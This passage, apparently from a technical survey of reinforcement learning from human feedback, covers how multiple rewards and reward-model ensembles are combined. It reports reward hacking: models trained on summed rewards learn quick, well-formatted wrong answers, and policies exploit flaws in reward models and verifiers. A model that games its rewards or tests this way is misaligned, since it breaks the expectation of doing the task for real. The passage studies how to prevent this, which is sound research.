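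The Bayesian methods described earlier use a different kind of weight. When sources measure the same quantity with independent Gaussian errors, the best estimate weights each source by one over the variance of its errors. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which combines real differences in quality with errors. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Source A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and source B's have one of 2:

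| Training signal | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.89 |
| B alone | 0.45 |
| Sum of the raw scores | 0.70 |
| Sum of the normalized scores | 0.80 |
| Sum weighted by the size of the errors | 0.90 |

Normalizing is better than adding the raw scores, but using A alone is better than either. The best combination gives A 16 times the weight of B and is barely better than A alone. To find those weights, the designer needs to know how large each source's errors are, which requires some outputs of known quality. If the sources measure different goals, the designer can't choose the weights from the errors alone.

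The example also assumes that B's errors are random. If B consistently overrates long answers, the policy can learn to write them. Normalization would then make a one-standard-deviation rise in B's score add as much to the combined reward as a one-standard-deviation rise in A's.

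## When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

A sum of rewards can mislead training even when every reward in it is accurate. Suppose a designer wants a language model's answers to be correct, properly formatted and short, and gives one point for each. A short, properly formatted wrong answer still earns two points, and the model can learn to write those much sooner than it can learn to solve the problems. As these wrong answers become more common, correct ones become rare, and the model has fewer of them to learn from.

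In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this failure aggregation-induced reward hacking. One of their mathematics runs gave equal weights to accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and length together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

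### Why a wrong answer can be the better bet

The scoring rules in that experiment made guessing attractive. A response earned the format point only if it consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. It earned the full point for length up to 2,800 tokens and nothing for length at 3,000, where generation stopped. A response cut off at that limit also lacked an answer and a closing tag, so it lost all three points.

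Suppose a model earns 2 points for quickly giving a wrong answer in the right format. If it works through the problem instead, it earns 3 points for reaching the right answer and 0 if it runs out of room first. Working through the problem then has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. If accuracy were the only reward, any chance of success would be enough. Weighting accuracy at 1.5 and each of the other two rewards at 0.75 lowers the threshold to one half.

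Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 86% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 26% of those in the harder AIME. After training with equally weighted rewards, it solved 72% and 7%. On AIME, guessing had a higher expected total reward than working through the problems, so training reinforced guessing. On MATH-500, working through the problems should have had the higher expected reward, which suggests that the model carried the habit of guessing over to problems it could have solved.

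Recovering from this habit is hard. Yuan and colleagues trained with groups of eight outputs per prompt. If all the problems were equally difficult, 91% of groups would contain at least one correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, compared with only 53% at 0.090. In groups with no correct answer, accuracy gives no signal, so only format and length can affect the update.

Reward sums that let easy rewards crowd out a hard one are common. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists the rewards from one ordinary training setup. In mathematics, a correct answer is worth 2.0 points, and five easy checks on layout and completeness add up to 1.7. In programming, passing all the tests is worth 1.0, and the other rewards add up to 2.1. Suppose three programs fail the tests but earn all the other rewards, while a fourth passes the tests and parses without errors but earns nothing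 else. The first three get 2.1 points each and the fourth gets 1.5, so GRPO gives the only working program an advantage of −1.73. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct output can receive a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the one for correctness.

### Raising the weight of rewards that lag

One remedy is to change the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which tracks a running average $\mu_i$ of each reward, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the change $\Delta_i$ in the average since the last step. It then computes three factors:

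$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

Here $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, which is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when it is large. The number $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The shortfall factor $S_i$ is large for a reward that lags behind the others. The volatility factor $V_i$ is large when scores vary a lot relative to their average, and the progress factor $P_i$ is large when the average has stalled or fallen. The weight is the product of the three, rescaled so that the $K$ weights average 1:

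$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Suppose AMRP took over at step 40 of the failed run, with accuracy at 0.09 and format and length at 0.94 each. If every reward is pass-or-fail and the scores have not changed recently, the settings from the mathematics experiments ($k_s = k_p = 5$, $\lambda = 1$) give a shortfall factor of 2.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. The volatility factor is 4.1 for accuracy and 1.3 for each of the others. The weights are then 2.87 for accuracy and 0.065 each for format and length, so a wrong answer with the right format and length earns 0.13 points instead of 2.

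Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with fixed weights and with two versions of an earlier method, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, developed to stop weak scores from lagging behind. One version raises the weights of rewards with low scores, and the other raises the weights of those that have recently improved most. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, AMC and AIME:

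| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

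Three of the other methods beat fixed equal weights on all three criteria, so a policy with a higher total was achievable. This supports the claim that the equal-weight run got stuck.

AMRP's improvement is of a different kind. It has by far the highest accuracy, but its format and length scores of about 70% pull its mean below that of fixed equal weights. Whether AMRP did better therefore depends on how much accuracy matters. If format and length matter equally, AMRP beats fixed equal weights when accuracy matters more than 2.1 times as much as either of them, and beats the better version of DRBO when it matters more than 5.4 times as much. Most people who want mathematics problems solved would probably accept both ratios, but that is a judgement about goals, and it is implicit in the method. AMRP's accuracy is 23 points higher than that of fixed equal weights, but about 18 of those points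 reflect how far training with fixed equal weights lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 55.9%.

The comparison doesn't show whether the weights need to adapt. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights that favored accuracy by at most 2 to 1, while AMRP weighted it 44 to 1 in the example above. A fixed weighting that extreme, or training on accuracy alone, might have done as well. Using the 2-to-1 preference as a permanent starting point inside AMRP gave 60.2%, about the same as AMRP without it.

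The smaller differences in their results are also hard to interpret, because the main results come from single runs. AIME accounts for a third of the average but has only 30 different problems. The evaluation included each problem 32 times, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so the copies should have produced nearly identical answers. Removing the progress factor lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, almost entirely because of a drop on AIME equivalent to about three problems. This factor has little effect at the settings used. If a reward's running average falls by 0.02 in one step, the factor rises by only 7%. The overall advantage in accuracy is better supported, since AMRP scored between 54.5% and 60.7% across all the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, always above DRBO.

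The gain is easier to accept when AMRP improves every criterion, as it did in a test where models answered questions from supplied documents. Training rewarded correct answers and citations that supported the text. With fixed equal weights, a model could cite the right document and fluently describe a government department without giving the name the question asked for. For Llama-3.1-8B, AMRP raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. In a third test, a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tended to rise together. AMRP gained only about half a point in that test, measured by the same reward model that supplied the training scores.

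The severity of the original failure also depends on the training algorithm. With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, fixed equal weights gave 52.5% accuracy in mathematics instead of 37.5%, and AMRP raised it to 57.2%. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that estimates its baseline with a second network, fixed equal weights gave 54.3% and AMRP gave 57.8%.

Other methods also adjust weights during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept a higher weight than conciseness. They attribute this to accuracy being harder and needing continual learning.

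### Paying the easy reward only when the hard one is met

Another remedy is a gate, which pays an easy reward $r_k$ only if a harder reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model receives the format and length rewards only when its answer is correct, the quick guess from the earlier example gets no reward, and working through the problem has a higher expected reward as long as it has any chance of success.

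Liu and colleagues tested a gate and lower weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with the same correctness reward and 4,000-token limit as in their other mathematics runs. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight. These are the AIME results with GDPO:

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Over-length, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over-length, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
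| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

The untrained model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the length limit. Without the gate, halving the length weight changed little, and accuracy stayed below the untrained model's at every weight. Adding the gate raised accuracy above that level at every weight, but many more answers were too long than without it. Across five sets of mathematics problems, with a length weight of 1, the gate raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. Liu and colleagues didn't try an ungated weight well below 0.25, so we can't tell whether one would have had the same effect.

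The gate was less helpful with ordinary GRPO. At a length weight of 1, adding the gate left average accuracy at 68.3% and raised the share of over-length answers from 0.9% to 10.7%. Accuracy reached 70.6% only when Liu and colleagues combined the gate with a length weight of 0.25, which left 20.2% of answers over the limit.

Lowering the weight on the length reward does so little partly because in some groups every answer is wrong. In those groups, only the length reward differs between outputs, and GRPO cancels its weight by dividing by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

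When GRPO compares only two outputs, it preserves only which score is higher, so the size of their advantages doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If both answers are wrong and the length reward falls gradually with each extra token, a one-token difference in length pushes the model toward shorter answers as strongly as a thousand-token difference. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses this case but incorrectly argues that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more similar. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, both wrong answers get zero and the push disappears.

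A gate also withholds information. While a model gets almost everything wrong, it learns nothing about the gated goals, which is a problem if one of them, such as a readable format, helps the verifier find the answer. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, therefore leaves a small format reward outside the gate:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistent}})$$

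The reward for steps that match a reference solution counts only when the final answer is right. A wrong answer scores at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, so good formatting can't raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's.

When the harder reward has many possible values, the designer has to choose how high it must be before the easier one is given. Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, trained a model to convert images of pages into structured text. They rewarded well-formed tables, formulas and markup only if the text itself was at least 70% accurate. A page at 69% gets none of these rewards, while one at 70% can get all of them. Their method beat ordinary GRPO, but they didn't test the accuracy requirement separately from GDPO-style normalization, so we don't know how much the requirement contributed.

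A gradual gate avoids the jump. *What Broke & Why* used the following rule for a search agent, where $F_1$ measures how well the answer matches the reference on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(r_{\text{grounding}} + r_{\text{cost}} + r_{\text{redundancy}} + r_{\text{action}})$$

As $F_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the sigmoid $\sigma(F_1)$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so most of the gating comes from multiplying by $F_1$ itself. The secondary rewards get a weight of 0% at $F_1 = 0$, 31% at $F_1 = 0.5$ and 73% at $F_1 = 1$. This rule can cause problems when the secondary terms are penalties, because they don't apply to a completely wrong answer. If the penalties add up to less than −1.37, a perfect answer scores lower than a completely wrong one.

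*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a length score. When the task reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to a gate. With continuous task rewards, multiplication matched ordinary GRPO on the task while shortening the answers. Hard gates at various thresholds did worse and produced answers that were too short.

### Diminishing returns

Gates require the designer to put one reward first. A third remedy treats the rewards alike, but makes additional points on any reward count for less once an output is good enough on it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a rule for reward models trained on comparisons.

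They start from what the trained policy should produce. Let $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a person would judge completion $y$ good. Ideally the policy would keep the starting model's habits but favour completions that are likely to be good:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$, as explained in the first section. The two expressions match if $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$.

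The derivation then needs a definition of "good". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a completion good if a person would prefer it to a reference completion for the same prompt. If the reference has a score of $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that preference as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, so the reward for training is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

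Subtracting the reference score also removes the reward model's arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The transformed score rises by about 0.95 per point of raw score when a completion is three points below the reference, by 0.5 at the reference, and by only 0.05 three points above it. Suppose one completion beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores changes it by only 1%. The smaller change is sensible because a reward model probably can't distinguish two such completions reliably.

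With several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the goal is an output that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the completion, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the transformed scores therefore corresponds to a logical "and". Consider two completions that are equally likely under the starting model:

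| Completion | Chance of being helpful enough | Chance of being harmless enough | Sum of raw scores above the references | Chance of both | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal because B's extra harmlessness makes up for its lack of helpfulness. The transformed sum is higher for A, and with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy produces A 1.8 times as often as B.

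This behaviour depends on the reference. Far below it, the transformed score rises almost as steeply as the raw one, so strength on one property can still make up for weakness on another. For example, two scores that are each 3 below the reference total −6.10 after the transformation, and scores 1 and 5 below it total −6.32. If the reference is too low, every output counts as good and training stops improving the outputs too early.

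The 2024 tests used a small language model, PaLM-2-XXS, with reward models of 220 million parameters. When training for one property at a time, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. Training on transformed scores gave better results than training on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced two habits that the reward models overrated, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

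An output counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both under PPO and when choosing the best of up to 191 outputs. It was already ahead before the policy had moved far enough for much reward hacking, which suggests that the "and" effect helped. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could detect mistakes specific to the smaller reward models but would probably share the raters' biases.

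### What happens when a check is wrong

Each remedy assumes something about what a low or high score means, and a faulty score shows where the assumption matters.

AMRP assumes that a reward with a low, unsteady average should get more weight, so, like DARA, it can amplify the reward from a faulty verifier. A verifier that passes 9% of outputs at random has the same average and spread as the accuracy reward in the earlier example, so AMRP would give it the same weight of 2.87. Random noise would then dominate the training signal. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

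Gating requires a reliable gating reward, because every other reward depends on it. Suppose a model finds a trick that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer. In the equal-weight sum, the trick raises the score of a short, well-formatted wrong answer from 2 to 3. If correctness gates both other rewards, the trick raises that score from 0 to 3, which is three times the gain. The verifier can also wrongly reject a correct answer, for example because the answer writes a fraction in an unexpected way, and with gating that answer loses credit for its format and length too.

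The log-sigmoid sum limits the harm when a reward model overrates an output, since points far above the reference add almost nothing. But it does not limit the harm when a reward model underrates one. Suppose an output is 3 points above the reference on every property, but one of three reward models mistakenly puts it 5 points below. The raw sum is 1, still higher than the 0 for an output that only matches the reference on all three. The transformed sum is −5.1, well below the −2.1 for the output that matches the reference. The transformed sum also assumes that the judgements are independent. If two of the reward models measure the same thing and each gives a 50% chance that an output is good, the formula puts the chance of passing both at 25%, when it is really 50%.

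## Scoring with several reward models at once

Unlike the log-sigmoid sum, which combines reward models that measure different properties, an ensemble combines several reward models trained for the same purpose. Each model scores every output, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into one. The designer hopes the models make mistakes on different outputs, so the others can correct or outweigh the one that is wrong.

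Reward models trained on the same comparisons still differ, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of several sizes to score summaries. Within each size, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But as reinforcement learning changed a policy, the models disagreed more and more about its outputs, which is when a designer most needs scores from more than one model.

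### Aggregation rules

Suppose $k$ reward models give an output the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. Their mean and variance are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The common rules are:

- the mean, $\bar r$
- the median, which is the middle score
- the minimum, $\min_i r_i$
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\bar r - \lambda s^2$
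- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, $\bar r - \lambda s$

The last three are cautious, because disagreement among the reward models lowers the result. Taking the minimum is also called worst-case optimization, although here it applies to each output separately rather than to a whole policy.

Suppose five models score two answers to the same question, and the fifth model badly overrates an answer that is off topic. With $\lambda = 0.5$ for the variance and $\lambda = 1$ for the deviation, the rules give these results:

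| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but correct | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.2 | **2** | **2** | **2.12** | **1.8** |
| Off topic | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | **2.4** | 1 | 1 | −1.52 | −0.4 |

Only the mean ranks the off-topic answer first. Now suppose the plain answer competes with an excellent one that the fifth model underrates, perhaps because of an unusual layout:

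| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but correct | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.2 | 2 | **2** | **2.12** | **1.8** |
| Excellent | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | **3** | **4** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

This time all three cautious rules select the worse answer. A policy trained on them would learn to avoid answers that the fifth model underrates, even if the other four models score them highly.

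The median is right in both tables, but only because just one model is wrong in each. If two more models give the off-topic answer an 8, its median rises from 1 to 8 while its minimum stays at 1. If all five give it an 8, every rule returns 8.

When reward models differ mostly through ordinary noise, averaging their scores works better than taking the median or the minimum. Suppose each score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. With five models, the error of the mean has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum is also too low by 1.16 on average, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the shift is the same for every output. Taking the minimum is justified only if the models occasionally overestimate the reward by a large amount.

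### Giving the scores a common zero

Before applying most of these rules, the designer has to make the scores comparable, because a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point that can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose model 1 gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 0, and model 2 gives them 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Adding 5 to both of model 1's scores changes none of its predictions, but both minimums then come from model 2, and B wins with 2 against 1. The median and the two penalties for disagreement have the same problem. The mean doesn't, because the shift raises it equally for both answers and A stays half a point ahead.

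Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero points by adding a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The second term is zero when the two scores are negatives of each other, so a pair whose scores differ by 2 points tends to settle near +1 and −1. Subtracting each model's score for a shared reference answer, as the log-sigmoid method does, would also give the scores a common zero. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need this correction.

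### Training against five reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the true reward. The gold model labelled pairs of answers from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels.

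They made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, because human raters often disagree at least that much. Each ensemble usually had five members, all started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data.

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance as ways to combine reward models' scores. Under best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model. The minimum and the variance-penalized mean showed no overoptimization. The plain mean also avoided it with clean labels, but with noisy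 labels the gold score eventually fell.

A percentage change in a score depends on where the scale's zero is, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the 44-million-parameter ensembles had a higher gold score than those chosen by a single model about 58% of the time, whichever rule the ensemble used. With 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for averaging and 74% for the variance penalty. For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from having several models, and the choice of rule added little.

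The rule mattered more under the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, averaging won only 51% of comparisons with a single model, while the minimum won 58% and the variance penalty 59%. Averaging let the policy move toward outputs on which the models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training under averaging, compared with a 20% rise with the variance penalty.

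Even the cautious rules did not fully prevent overoptimization under PPO, which suggests that the policy found outputs that all five models overrated. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final gold score. When Coste and colleagues extended the training with noisy labels from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles with the small penalty remained stable.

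Validation loss, the usual test for choosing a reward model, did not work here, so training five and keeping the best was not a reliable alternative to combining them. The model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Combining four models worked noticeably better than combining three, and adding a fifth usually helped little.

The experiment is strong evidence that ensembles can correct random errors, such as those caused by reversed labels. It is weaker evidence that they can correct human raters' mistakes, because those also follow patterns that every model in the ensemble can learn. Coste and colleagues recommended repeating the test with other data, larger models and reward models retrained on fresh feedback.

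### How much caution to apply

The variance penalty requires a value for $\lambda$, and Coste and colleagues found that many values worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a way to derive it. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight from the models with high scores to those with low scores, but pays a price for moving away from equal weights. The price is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. If the opponent does as much harm as is worth the price, the output's value is

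$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for shifting weight is too large for the opponent to shift any, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

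With $\beta = 1$, the off-topic answer in the first table gets 1.22, just above its minimum score of 1. The variance penalty with the matching $\lambda$ of 0.5 gave it −1.52, which is below all five models' scores, so no weighting of the models can produce it. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8 are far from normally distributed, and the variance penalty lowers an answer's result as much for a surprisingly high score as for a surprisingly low one.

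Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula reacts strongly to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

They also suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as $\beta$, which would leave nothing to tune. At the coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, a hundred times their value of 0.5. Hahami and colleagues link the two coefficients only for simplicity and allow them to differ, so the designer still has to choose how cautious to be. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the recommended value.

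### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model. During reinforcement learning, every member must score every output, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the benefit of an ensemble without the extra computation.

Several reward models can share most of one network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) process the text with one large network, followed by several small linear layers, called heads, that each produce a score. The lowest score is the reward. They tested three heads against a full ensemble of three 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to evaluate the results. After PPO, both led to similar gold scores and avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. The version with heads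 also needed one pass through the comparison data rather than three.

They used three members partly on the grounds that Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth, so a larger full ensemble might have done better than the heads. Sharing the network also limits what the heads can correct. If the shared part represents two answers identically, every head gives them the same score.

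Another way is to average the reward models' weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up each model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to make one new model. This works because the reward models are all fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, and their weights remain close together. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, because a network's output depends on its weights in complicated ways. To make the copies differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the training settings and the stage of earlier training from which each copy started.

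They explain the difference between averaging scores and averaging weights with a simplified two-layer model. Suppose a share $p$ of the training runs learns to use a certain feature of the text. Averaging the scores gives this feature a strength of $p$. Averaging the weights gives it a strength of $p^2$, because the averaging multiplies it by $p$ in each layer. If only one run in five learns a quirk from mislabelled data, its strength is 0.2 when scores are averaged and 0.04 when weights are averaged. But if every run learns that longer answers are better, $p = 1$ and both methods keep that preference at full strength.

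The reward models in the WARM (weight-averaged reward models) experiments were trained on a larger language model's choices between pairs of summaries. When a quarter of the training labels were reversed, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. It was also slightly more accurate than the ensemble on summaries from other language models. A policy trained with WARM beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that supplied the labels also judged these comparisons, so the result measures how closely the policies follow that model's preferences rather than people's.

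WARM also did better than averaging scores during reinforcement learning, but Ramé and colleagues tried score averaging with only two reward models, to save computation. WARM led even when it also used two, so the comparison was fair at that size, but it provides little evidence of how WARM compares with using five or more models and a cautious rule. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed the decline without raising the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. Averaging weights also leaves only one score, so the designer can no longer see the disagreement between models that cautious rules depend on.

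Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create variety inside one network and then remove it. They use a mixture of experts, a type of network that keeps several versions of some layers and sends each token through only a few of them. The method has three steps:

1. Copy certain layers of a fine-tuned language model eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router selects among the other seven.
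2. Train this larger network on comparisons, with the shared expert always contributing 75% of the layer's output.
3. Merge the eight copies into one by taking a weighted average. The shared expert keeps its 75%, and 1,000 comparisons determine how to divide the rest among the other seven.

The merged reward model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long to score a batch. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

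Fu and Xue tested this on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare the resulting policies. When the router selected six experts per token, the merged model's policy beat the policy trained on the ensemble's mean in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. When it selected four, the merged model's policy won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged models' gold score still fell after its peak but ended well above a single reward model's.

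The reward models in this study were weak. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the single model agreed with people only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the best merged model reached 57.6%. Methods that improve weak models may help a good one much less. Fu and Xue acknowledge that they haven't tested larger models.

### Later tests of the early results

Using several reward models has proved more reliably useful than combining their scores cautiously. Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human comparisons and reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used the mean score of five of the largest models, all based on the same pretrained model, to choose among several summaries. The chosen summaries had a win rate of 87.3% over the untuned policy's summaries, compared with 85.3% for the average single model. The rules for combining scores gave similar results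 overall, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The more cautious rules, the minimum and the deviation penalty, did slightly better than the mean only for smaller reward models on summaries. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors.

Fu and Xue's comparisons support the same conclusion. Their six-expert model beat the policy trained on the mean by a smaller margin than it beat those trained on the minimum and on the variance penalty, which suggests that averaging was the strongest of the three. All these runs used the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues recommended.

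*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies reward models retrained over several rounds of feedback, a question Coste and colleagues had left open. Different ways of combining the reward models performed similarly, so the paper recommends choosing between them by how much compute they need. Ensembles and taking the minimum score improved most when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters. By the fourth round they were approaching the results of a simpler method that trains on the data from all rounds together.

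Recent summaries of this research are consistent with ensembles having a limited benefit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious rules substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when labels are noisy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. None of these experiments shows how much an ensemble would help with reward models far larger than 3 billion parameters.

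A designer could instead use the extra computation for one larger reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of making reward models estimate their own uncertainty, and found that model size and initialization affected accuracy and calibration most. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models, so combining the two approaches can bring further gains. But they compared ensembles with single models of the same size, so their results don't show whether five small models work better than one large one for the same total computation.

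## Errors that the sources share

Averaging reduces independent errors but not errors that all the sources share. In most ensembles the errors are partly shared, and a short calculation shows how much averaging helps.

Suppose $J$ judges score the same answers. Each judge's error $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors is made up of $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $J$ and therefore its variance by $J^2$:

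$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

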